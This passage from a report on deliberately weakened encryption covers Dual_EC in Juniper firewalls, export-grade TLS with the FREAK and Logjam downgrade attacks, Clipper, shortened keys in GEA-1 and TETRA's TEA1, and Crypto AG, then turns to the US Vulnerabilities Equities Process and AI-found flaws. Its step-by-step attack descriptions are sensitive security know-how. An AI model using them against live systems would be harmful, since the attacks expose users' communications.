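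By August 2012 someone had broken into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, changing little more than the point's first coordinate and the answer that the built-in self-test expected. Juniper's official updates then carried the new Q, which let whoever held its matching secret read VPN traffic and shut out anyone who held the old one. By April 2013 someone had also added a hidden password that gave full control of the firewall, apparently in a separate operation.

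In October 2013, after NIST's warning, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31. By then neither claim was true. On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. Its first repair only restored the original Q. Juniper promised to remove Dual_EC only after the press reported the researchers' findings.

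The researchers reconstructed this history by reverse-engineering dozens of ScreenOS versions. Several experienced people who already suspected a bug in the routine missed the faulty counter until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out on Twitter. The laboratory that had certified ScreenOS as using X9.31 missed it too. To test the attack, the team bought a Juniper firewall, installed a point whose secret they knew, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic. A strong shared password would have stopped the attack on the older version of the connection protocol, but it made no difference on the newer version.

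Who changed the point is less certain. Bloomberg attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government. Kostyuk and Landau accept this attribution and conclude that a hostile state hijacked a back door built by the NSA. The firmware cannot confirm the attribution because it shows only what the intruder changed.

### What the case shows about NOBUS

In theory, Dual_EC was an excellent NOBUS weakness because outsiders could not feasibly exploit it without the secret number. The intruder avoided needing that number by replacing Q with a new value whose secret was known. The security of this kind of back door therefore depends on every company that builds it into a product, as well as on the agency keeping its own secret safe. Juniper's customers included the US federal government, whose communications the NSA is supposed to protect.

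By changing a few numbers in Dual_EC, the intruder gained the ability to read traffic by listening. Building the same capability into a product without a back door would have taken far more extensive changes, which someone would have been more likely to notice. An intruder who can rewrite a company's source code can still do great damage without an existing back door. The hidden password did not depend on Dual_EC and also went unnoticed for more than two and a half years, but it only let an attacker log in.

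It is still unclear how much the case counts against the agencies. If nobody held Juniper's original secret, no agency had exclusive access to lose. In that case the main lesson is about the design, which let an intruder gain access by replacing one ordinary-looking number with another of their choosing.

### NIST's reforms

NIST had to explain how it had approved such an algorithm. Its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of advisers, asked a panel of outside experts for their individual views and reported in July 2014. NIST said the experts had found "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses". Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* gave the causes as too little expertise in some areas of cryptography and too much trust in the NSA. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee did not tell it to stop. Help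 Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise* quotes the committee as saying of the NSA's advice that NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method and a member of the panel, wanted NIST and the NSA to put all their communication about standards in writing and on the public record. NIST adopted part of this in 2016. It now accepts proposals for standards only in writing, and it will name the NSA as a designer of any standard the agency helps to design. Outsiders still can't see everything, because the law keeps some NSA employees' names secret, and both agencies normally review requests for documents about their joint work and may remove information exempt from disclosure.

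NIST had also more than tripled its number of cryptographers by 2019, and the budget of the division responsible for cryptography rose from about $9 million in 2004 to $32 million in 2021. Under the new rules, the Dual_EC standard would have had to name the NSA, which might have made more people ask about Q. But the rules can't guarantee that anyone will find a well-hidden weakness, so NIST still depends on outside cryptographers who are willing to look for one.

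### Why NIST kept its position

In 2003 an American delegation was able to replace ISO's whole draft with one that contained Dual_EC, but ISO later became less willing to take the NSA's word. When the agency asked it to standardise Simon and Speck, two ciphers the NSA had designed, other participants wanted to know the security reasoning behind them. The NSA kept refusing to explain, according to Kostyuk and Landau, and that was enough for ISO to eventually reject both.

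NIST fared much better. When it began looking for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from 25 countries. Kostyuk and Landau trace much of cryptographers' goodwill toward NIST to the contest that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. NIST had invited the world's cryptographers to attack one another's proposals in public, and it chose a Belgian design. Many cryptographers knew NIST's staff and saw Dual_EC as something the NSA had done to NIST. Steve Lipner, a computer security expert who advised on NIST's reforms, called it something "that happened" to the institute.

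Self-interest also played a part. Federal agencies often have to use NIST's cryptographic standards, which guarantees a market, and foreign companies then tend to adopt them too. One senior cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that an algorithm NIST chooses "is used all over the world".

Cryptographers also had no other source of standards they trusted. They distrust standards from China and Russia. Europe has the expertise, but its governments treat cryptography as a matter of national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each country. Senior European cryptographers said that Germany, France and Britain had opposed a joint effort. Companies can write standards too, but their rivals suspect them of favouring themselves.

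This is a convincing account of why people kept working with NIST, but it is weaker evidence that they trusted it. A cryptographer with doubts might still take part because no other contest mattered as much. Kostyuk and Landau rely heavily on interviews with NIST staff and people who had worked with the institute, and Landau once sat on a federal board that advises it. They acknowledge that some participants, including Bernstein, remained distrustful.

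Suspicion also spread to NIST standards that were probably sound. In 1997 NIST had recommended elliptic curves that the NSA had generated. After 2013 some cryptographers began to doubt them, although Kostyuk and Landau point out that the method used to generate them was public and nobody has found a weakness. Standards groups started to consider replacements. Google didn't consult NIST before choosing Curve25519, which Bernstein had published years earlier, for encrypted web connections. Microsoft's researchers had proposed their own curves, but its product teams followed Google.

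## Which other systems were weakened on purpose, and who paid later?

The weakness in Dual_EC was unusually selective, because only someone with the secret number could exploit it in the official version. Governments also had cruder ways to keep other people's encryption readable. They capped its strength by law, proposed to hold copies of the keys, helped design ciphers that secretly shortened their keys, and bought a company that made cipher machines. Anyone with a fast enough computer could exploit the weaknesses left by the legal caps and the shortened keys once they learned of them.

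### Export-grade encryption

In the early 1990s, US law treated encryption as a munition, under the same rules as rocket launchers. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that companies could sell any encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to export it, and the government made clear that it would not license anything it couldn't break. Companies therefore built weaker, "export-grade" versions. *What's in a Downgrade?* (2018) gives the limits as 40 bits for ordinary keys and 512 bits for public-key methods. (Public keys have to be longer because attackers have shortcuts. In RSA, for example, the public key contains the product of two secret primes, which an attacker can try to factor.) According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), 512-bit RSA was considered strong enough for everyday use, though the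 US government could still break it.

The designers of TLS and its predecessor, SSL, built these weak modes into the protocols. The government relaxed the rules by the end of the decade, but many web servers kept the weak modes so that they could still work with old software. This looked harmless because modern browsers never requested them, but in 2015 researchers found two ways to make a connection use them.

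Karthikeyan Bhargavan, of the French research institute INRIA, and his colleagues discovered the first attack, FREAK. The attacker has to sit between the browser and the server and be able to change what they send:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit key, vouched for by its genuine certificate.
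3. The browser should reject a key of a kind it never requested, but a bug in many browsers made them accept it.
4. The attacker factors the key, works out the key for the session, and can then read or alter the traffic.

By 2015 anyone could factor a 512-bit key within hours for as little as $100, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of guides to TLS. That is too slow to intercept a connection live, but Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) pointed out that Apache, a widely used web server, by default made one export key when it started and reused it until it shut down. An attacker could break that key once and use it against every vulnerable browser that connected.

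Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) scanned the internet to track the exposure. When the researchers announced the attack on 3 March, 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA, as did 9.6 per cent of those at the million most popular domains. Vulnerable browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android. Among the exposed sites were whitehouse.gov, the FBI's tips page and nsa.gov.

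*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traced the second attack, Logjam, to a mistake in TLS itself rather than a browser bug. In a Diffie-Hellman connection, the server signs its prime, but the signature does not cover whether the prime is for export-grade or ordinary mode. The attacker asks the server for export-grade Diffie-Hellman, receives a signed 512-bit prime, and passes it to the browser as if it were for ordinary mode. The attacker then has to find the server's secret number before the browser times out.

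The attacker can do most of this work in advance, because two primes accounted for 92 per cent of the popular sites that accepted the export mode. After the team spent a week on each prime, breaking a connection took a median of 70 seconds. Browsers normally give up sooner, but the team found that certain warning messages reset the timer and could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the top million domains, and between 3 and 5 per cent of all servers with trusted certificates.

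These figures measure exposure, not actual theft, but one of the exposed systems was used in a live election. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) found that the Australian state's online voting site used an outside server that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman with a fixed prime. After one advance calculation, an attacker could have interfered with voting sessions in any browser.

The export rules made foreign traffic readable to the US government, which at first harmed foreign users. About fifteen years after the rules ended, Americans were exposed too. The law was only one cause, since FREAK also needed a browser bug, Logjam needed a protocol mistake, and both needed administrators who had left old settings on. But those errors were dangerous only because there was a weak mode to fall back to. Blaze also describes a harm that nobody can measure. The rules discouraged companies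 from including strong encryption in their products just as engineers were laying the foundations of the web.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with the Data Encryption Standard, and the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a chip called Clipper that would let the police decrypt calls. This arrangement is called key escrow, because someone other than the users holds a copy of the key. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model. The government would also let other manufacturers export strong encryption if it came with this kind of access, which gave them an incentive to include it.

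Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Before two chips could communicate, each sent the other a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) containing its 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the call's key with its own "unit key", then encrypted the whole field with a key that all the chips shared. Police who tapped a call would read the serial number and take it to two escrow agencies. Each agency held a share of the unit key, and police needed both shares.

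The scheme depended on each chip decrypting nothing until it received a valid LEAF. In 1994 Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this on a computer card that the NSA had given him, which used a related chip. He found that the receiving chip could not check the encrypted copy of the key, because it did not have the sender's unit key. It could check only the checksum, which had 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random LEAFs on a chip until one passed, which took about that many attempts. The other chip would accept the fake LEAF and the call would go ahead under Skipjack, but the police would find nothing useful in the fake LEAF.

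NIST (1994) replied that the system had met its basic design goal and pointed out that it was voluntary. AT&T argued, in remarks published by the digital rights group EFF, that the card was a different case because its user could get at the LEAF, while a Clipper phone generated it during the call. This was a fair defence of the phone, but it did not help against someone who built their own device around the chip.

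The flaw Blaze found weakened the government's access but left users as secure as before. The risk to users came from the database of escrowed keys, which Blaze calls a very attractive target. Thieves never had much reason to steal the keys, because AT&T was the only company to make a full product and the government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade. The harm was mostly lost money and time, though anyone who had wanted the original AT&T phone could no longer get one.

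The police had warned that they would lose evidence without such a scheme. According to the federal wiretap report for 2010, which Blaze cites, police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Investigators could usually get the unencrypted text, or the keys, from a computer at one end. The count predates most people's use of phones and messaging apps that encrypt by default, so it is weak evidence about the difficulties police face now.

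### Access for police as a target for spies

A later intrusion came closer to the danger that Clipper's critics had feared. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build the capacity for court-ordered wiretaps into their networks. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies and may have reached their wiretap systems.

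The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed part of this in a joint statement on 13 November 2024. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. They had also copied some of the information covered by court-ordered requests from American law enforcement. This information could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI is watching.

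The statement included no claim that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems or used them to start their own wiretaps. The case is therefore good evidence that intruders can capture what mandated access collects, but not that they got in because of the mandate. They could have stolen the call records from companies with no wiretap duty. In 1994 Congress required companies to give the police this access, and the requirement is still in force. The intrusion harmed the companies' customers and the investigators whom the access was supposed to help.

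### Secretly shortened keys in phones and radios

The export limits on web encryption were public, so a careful buyer could find out about them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) instead met export limits by producing ciphers that were much weaker than their key lengths suggested and keeping the designs secret.

One was GEA-1, a cipher that ETSI's experts designed in 1998 to protect GPRS, an early form of mobile internet. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and analysed it in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021). GEA-1 turns a 64-bit key into a 64-bit seed, then uses the seed to fill three registers (rows of 31, 32 and 33 bits), which it shuffles to produce its output. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers together hold 64 bits, so the pair should have close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but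 the way the seed fills them leaves only 2⁴⁰.

An attacker can store the outputs of the 32-bit register in a table, then try the 2⁴⁰ states of the other two until some combination reproduces output the attacker already knows. The attack needs only 65 bits of known output and about 45 gigabytes of memory.

To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers replaced the internal wiring of the two registers with random alternatives a million times. None came close to so large a loss. They also found ETSI's design report, which had required the algorithm to be "generally exportable". The report did not name the rules that the designers had in mind, but ETSI later told Vice, for *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*, that it had followed export regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1".

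ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the researchers found recent models that still supported it eight years later. Håvard Raddum, one of the team, told Vice that millions of users had apparently been poorly protected for years "to meet political requirements". Some operators at the time used no encryption at all, so the cipher was not always what exposed users. Ruhr University Bochum's *A Backdoor in Mobile Phone Encryption from the 90s Still Exists* reports that by 2021 most traffic had moved to 4G and had additional encryption, so the researchers no longer saw a serious threat to users.

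The TEA1 cipher has been in use longer and protects more dangerous equipment. It is part of TETRA, a radio standard that ETSI published in 1995 and that police forces use in most countries outside the United States. European emergency services have a stronger cipher, TEA2. TEA1 is for commercial users such as ports, railways and power companies, although some police and military forces outside Europe use it too. ETSI showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a strict secrecy agreement.

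Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio, which kept them encrypted in a protected part of its processor. The researchers used a software flaw to run their own code on the radio, then worked out the decryption key by measuring tiny differences in how long the processor took to decrypt data. They found that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits and uses only the result. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a standard laptop can find the right one in less than a minute.

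Other TETRA products had shortened keys. According to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, TEA4, a little-used commercial cipher, has an effective key of 56 bits. In 2025 the TETRA researchers found the same kind of reduction in an extra layer of end-to-end encryption that ETSI had recommended to remedy TEA1's weakness. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) notes that it isn't clear who uses that version.

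| Cipher | Stated key (bits) | Effective strength (bits) | Attacker's work falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 | 40 | 17 million |
| TEA1 | 80 | 32 | 280 trillion |
| TEA4 | 80 | 56 | 17 million |
| One end-to-end add-on for TETRA | 128 | 56 | 5 sextillion |

ETSI (2023) replied that it had specified TETRA's security "together with national security agencies", that export controls determined the strength of the encryption, and that it did not consider this a back door. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that some members of the expert group that designed TEA1 had worked for governments, and that an algorithm with a true 80-bit key "wouldn't be exportable". He said his committee did not know about the reduction until the designers delivered the cipher, and he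 thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST*, the researchers' site, responds to such claims with a video of the attack running on a consumer laptop from 1998.

Schneier replied in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* that ETSI had given "the very definition of a backdoor". His argument is stronger, because export controls explain why ETSI weakened the cipher but not why it let users believe they had 80 bits of protection. An ETSI spokeswoman said that manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have advised their customers. At least one manufacturer did mention it when this helped a sale. A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Rome, which Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) dates to 2006, describes a meeting about the Italian company Finmeccanica's plan to sell TETRA radios to Iran. A participant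 defending the sale said that the encryption was "less than 40-bits" and so too weak for military use.

The weakness therefore lasted for more than 25 years. Manufacturers gained permission to export, and governments presumably gained radio traffic they could read, though no public document shows that any agency read it. The users bore the risk and were the least able to discover it. Midnight Blue warns that an attacker could listen to security staff at an airport, or send false commands to open circuit breakers in an electrical substation. Murgatroyd doubted that an attacker could send false commands, because radios and base stations check each other's identity. The researchers reply that TETRA does not authenticate each message after that first check. Neither side knows of an actual attack on TEA1, but someone who only listened would leave no trace.

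TEA1 was a badly designed NOBUS weakness because the only secret was the algorithm itself, and every radio that used it contained a copy. ETSI also kept the replacement ciphers secret at first, on what Murgatroyd called the "strong recommendation" of governments, but published them in 2024.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, made a deal with the CIA in 1951, according to Gizmodo. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich, and the German broadcaster DW reports that they ran the company together. They hid their ownership and rigged the machines so they could easily read customers' messages. Crypto Museum, whose staff advised the journalists who investigated the company, describes this as a change from a "denial operation" to "active measures".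 The company sold machines well into this century and was broken up in 2018.

The evidence is unusually direct because Miller (2020) and reporters from German and Swiss television drew on a secret history that the CIA wrote in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence compiled in 2008. Miller's title, *The intelligence coup of the century*, is the CIA's own description of the operation. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries, and its customers were paying the agencies that spied on them. SecureWorld lists Iran, India, Pakistan, the Vatican and several Latin American military governments among those customers.

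The Crypto AG operation is the strongest example for the view that deliberate weakening can be worth the harm it does. The verdict comes from the agency that ran the operation, so it deserves some caution, but the scale of the access is hard to dispute. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. *US and Germany secretly owned Swiss cryptography company* (De Maesschalck, 2020) quotes a *Washington Post* account that the agencies still learned a great deal about both countries from other governments' dealings with them. The operation also did less damage to ordinary people's security than the weakened standards did, because Crypto AG's customers were mainly governments. The weakness therefore stayed with the targets, as it had with Enigma.

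The operation still harmed others. Most of the company's employees did not know who owned it, and in 1992 Iran arrested a salesman who did not know that the equipment he sold was rigged. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the operation and benefited from it. The finding was awkward for Switzerland because its neutrality had made the machines easier to sell. Some of the customers were governments that tortured and killed their opponents. Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, asks what American officials knew about such abuses from the intercepted messages, and whether they had a duty to expose or stop them.

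## How does a government decide whether to disclose a flaw?

Governments also exploit flaws that nobody planted. In the United States, ten departments and agencies decide together whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it secret, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

### From a secret policy to a public charter

For years the NSA decided on its own whether to disclose a flaw. From the 1990s until he retired in 2011, Richard George, the former technical director who defended Dual_EC, was responsible for reporting serious bugs to companies. In remarks published by Government Technology, he said anyone at the agency who found a flaw had to report it to an internal review board. If the NSA then contacted the company, it had to supply enough detail to show that the problem was real.

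A secret 2010 policy gave other agencies a say in whether to disclose a flaw. After EFF sued for a copy in 2014, the US government released a redacted version, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015). The policy created an Equities Review Board to settle disagreements by majority vote. The NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, would run the secretariat and was to stay "neutral and independent" of the NSA's interests. But anyone who found a flaw in NSA-certified cryptography had to report it to the NSA, which would submit it to the board "as appropriate".

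For three years the agencies did not follow the policy. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, described this period in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. He said the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, but the cases did not reach the National Security Council (NSC), where the president's advisers coordinate policy between agencies.

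In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a web server's memory. The flaw had been in the code since 2012, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. According to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014), the White House said agencies should disclose flaws unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need" to keep them secret.

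Daniel explained the policy in a White House blog post, *Heartbleed* (2014), listing nine questions for weighing a proposal to withhold a flaw. Some concerned the danger, including how widely important systems used the product, how much harm an enemy or a criminal could do, and whether the government would notice someone else using the flaw. Others concerned the benefit, such as how badly the government needed the intelligence and whether there was another way to get it. Daniel also asked whether the agencies could use a flaw briefly before disclosing it.

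The government published a full charter in November 2017, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The charter gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The 2010 policy had referred instead to the best interest of the government's own missions. The new default is only policy, so an administration can change it. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, told Zero Day he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing it, so that agencies keep a flaw secret unless there is a reason to disclose it.

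### One flaw's route through the process

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular make of firewall. If the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known, the NSA has to submit it, and the charter sets out what happens next:

1. The NSA sends the secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of the products affected, and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies.
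3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
4. If one objects, the agencies' experts have seven business days to look for an agreement. If they fail, they put options to the board.
5. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that disputes the result can take the case to the NSC.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the NSA tells the firewall's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public some other way.

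The board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. Its members come from the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the CIA, the ODNI, and the Office of Management and Budget. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command through Defense. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a retained flaw, it must tell the secretariat, and the board reconsiders its decision without waiting for the yearly review.

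The board can also choose something between full disclosure and full secrecy. Zero Day lists three such options: warning only selected organisations, limiting how agencies may use the flaw, and alerting the maker by "indirect means", which the policy does not explain.

In this example the NSA has found the flaw, made the first recommendation, run the secretariat and argued its case on the board. The secretariat does not make the decision, though, and the intelligence agencies are nominally a minority on the board. Commerce, Treasury and Energy have little reason to want American firewalls left vulnerable. The NSA's main advantage is probably knowledge, because it has studied the flaw and knows what intelligence could be gathered with it, while the other members depend heavily on its description. How often this matters is unknown. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence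 Committee, complained to Zero Day that the public can't tell how many decisions "involve offensive agencies outvoting defensive agencies".

The charter groups the board's criteria under four headings. The first, defense, covers how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage would follow, and whether the maker could fix it. The second covers the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, including whether the agencies could get the same result another way. The last two cover what would happen to the government's relations with companies and with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

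The charter gives these criteria no weights, and some are very hard to assess. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft has trouble judging the risk from many flaws. It may know how many direct customers use a piece of code but not who else has built it into a medical device or a cash machine, and a government board is unlikely to know more.

### Flaws that never reach the board

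The charter lets an agency leave a flaw out of the review if an agreement forbids the agency to tell the product's maker about it. The agency may have bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding.

The exception for purchases is harder to defend. Zero Day points out that a seller would want a non-disclosure agreement if it hoped to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have, for which "nobody but us" is least plausible. An agency can also avoid a review by signing a restrictive contract. There is no public evidence of how often agencies do this.

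The terms on which an agency buys a hacking tool can keep a flaw out of review. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party for a way into an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, then said the bureau could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. Without them, the FBI could use the tool but could not tell Apple what to fix.

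The exception for partners has a better justification. An ally that shares a flaw may be using it in its own operation, and would probably stop sharing if an American board could publish it. But the result for the public is the same, because an American agency knows of a flaw in products Americans use and no American board has considered disclosing it.

The 2010 policy also exempted flaws that agencies had found before it took effect, although agencies were still supposed to submit any that seemed especially dangerous. The charter excludes weaknesses caused by careless configuration and those in products that never had any security features.

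Agencies must still report excluded flaws to the chair of the board. The US Code's *Title 50* also requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the congressional intelligence committees a classified yearly report that counts these flaws by category. Another section of *Title 50* requires yearly reports, which may also be classified, on flaws and exploits that the intelligence agencies buy. A few members of Congress can therefore see how many flaws are excluded, but they cannot tell from the totals whether any particular flaw should have gone to the board.

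### What the numbers leave out

The best-known figure on disclosure comes from the NSA, which said in *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015) that it had "historically" released more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. This is not a share of all the flaws the NSA finds, because it leaves out any that skipped the review. The other 9 per cent included flaws that makers had already fixed, so the NSA deliberately withheld less than 9 per cent of the flaws counted.

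Schneier's objection to such percentages applies here too, because they count every flaw equally. In Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015), Chaouki Bekrar, whose company Zerodium buys zero-days from researchers, also noted that some flaws are more critical than others.

The 91 per cent figure does not show when the NSA disclosed the flaws either. Current and former officials said in The Japan Times' *NSA says usually discloses software vulnerabilities* (2015) that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before telling the makers. Daniel's question about using a flaw for a short time allowed for this. A flaw that the NSA used for three years and then reported would count as disclosed, although the public had no patch during that time.

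By early 2025, the only official annual count of disclosed flaws was ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Agencies had first submitted 29 of them that year, and the other ten were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered.

The two figures don't show how many flaws the government kept in 2023. The 91 per cent comes from an older review inside one agency, and nothing shows that it still held that year. If it did, the 29 disclosures would have come from about 32 new submissions, and the government would have kept only three. But the published count would also have been 29 if the board had considered 300 new flaws and kept 271.

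The ten reconsidered cases are the only public sign of how long the government keeps flaws. The board had decided at least once to keep each flaw, but ODNI does not give the dates or explain the change. The board may have found that someone else was exploiting the flaws, which would be useful evidence about the risk of rediscovery, or the agencies may have had no further use for them.

Congress also required a public count of how many disclosed flaws vendors later patched. ODNI said the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. Without it, the government can't tell the public how often disclosing a flaw, and giving up the intelligence it could have provided, resulted in a patch.

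Secrecy about individual flaws is easy to justify, because naming the affected product could be enough to lead an enemy to the flaw. That reason hardly applies to totals, because a foreign spy would still not know where to look if the government published how many flaws it had kept secret, for how long, and how many it had rated severe.

### Britain and China

GCHQ published its own procedure in November 2018. The default is also to disclose a flaw. A panel of technical experts considers each case first and passes those it thinks GCHQ should keep secret to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm. The NCSC's chief executive heads an oversight committee above the board and can refer the hardest cases to GCHQ's director and then to a minister. GCHQ reviews the flaws it keeps secret at least once a year.

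The British process runs mostly inside GCHQ, which has both offensive and defensive missions, whereas the American one gives civilian departments a vote. Britain gives more authority to its defensive staff, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors can examine the decisions, as they did in 2019. The American process has no comparable outside inspector. But GCHQ also excludes from its process flaws that partners have shared after a similar review of their own, and flaws in products their makers no longer support. Those unsupported products will probably never get a patch, but their users could still benefit from a warning to stop using them.

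Since 1 September 2021, China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have required a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also require the company to fix the flaw, and restrict researchers from publishing details before a patch is ready. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher can still report a Windows flaw to Microsoft.

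The rule can help a government defend its own power stations by alerting it to flaws early. It also gives the state a supply of flaws that usually have no patch yet. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced a route by which reports sent to the ministry could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained a rise in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days. The timing fits that explanation, but the hackers could have found the flaws themselves or bought them.

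American agencies, unlike China's, cannot make every company report its flaws within two days. The VEP covers only flaws the government already knows about, so it can be strict about disclosure and still leave the United States with a smaller supply than China's. This difference gives American officials a reason to value the flaws they have, but also a reason to patch them, since a Chinese agency may have a report of the same flaw.

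### Healey and Daniel's case for change

The VEP suits a government that finds a modest number of important flaws, each worth a discussion between experts. AI may greatly increase that number. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Daniel argue that because AI will discover so many flaws, the United States must change how it retains them for offensive operations, and they call for "moving beyond" the VEP. Daniel's support carries some weight because he was the White House official who defended the process after Heartbleed.

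They appear to be right about the volume. Google's threat intelligence researchers counted 5,045 publicly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of the flaws they identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. The researchers think this is largely because people use AI to examine the most sensitive parts of a system. An intelligence agency would presumably do the same.

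If the NSA's own finds grew at anything like this rate, a monthly meeting could not give each one a proper discussion. A yearly review would also be too infrequent. An agency that finds a flaw with AI should expect others with similar tools to find it soon, so a sensible decision to keep it secret may become reckless within a couple of months. The government could automatically disclose whole categories of flaw, such as those in software that hospitals depend on, and have the board consider only exceptions. It could also put an expiry date on each decision to keep a flaw secret, so that the agency would have to justify it again every few weeks. The White House has already set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the disclosure and repair of flaws found by AI, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

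There is still a good argument for keeping some flaws secret. Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit who published the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator, wanted them for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", as quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). An undisclosed flaw may be the only way into the systems of a foreign intelligence service that patches its machines promptly. The NSA says such access can also help defenders by uncovering worse flaws that the other side is using against American networks. If a government can get into a suspect's phone through an existing flaw, it has less reason to demand that makers build a back door into every phone.

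Disclosure can also do harm, so the charter's criteria include whether enough people will install a patch to offset what attackers learn from it. Help Net Security describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent discovered. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. Google's researchers suspect that AI is making it easier to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. Disclosure can temporarily increase the danger to customers who patch slowly. Keeping the flaw secret only postpones that danger, because the flaw will probably become known some day and the same customers will still be slow to patch.

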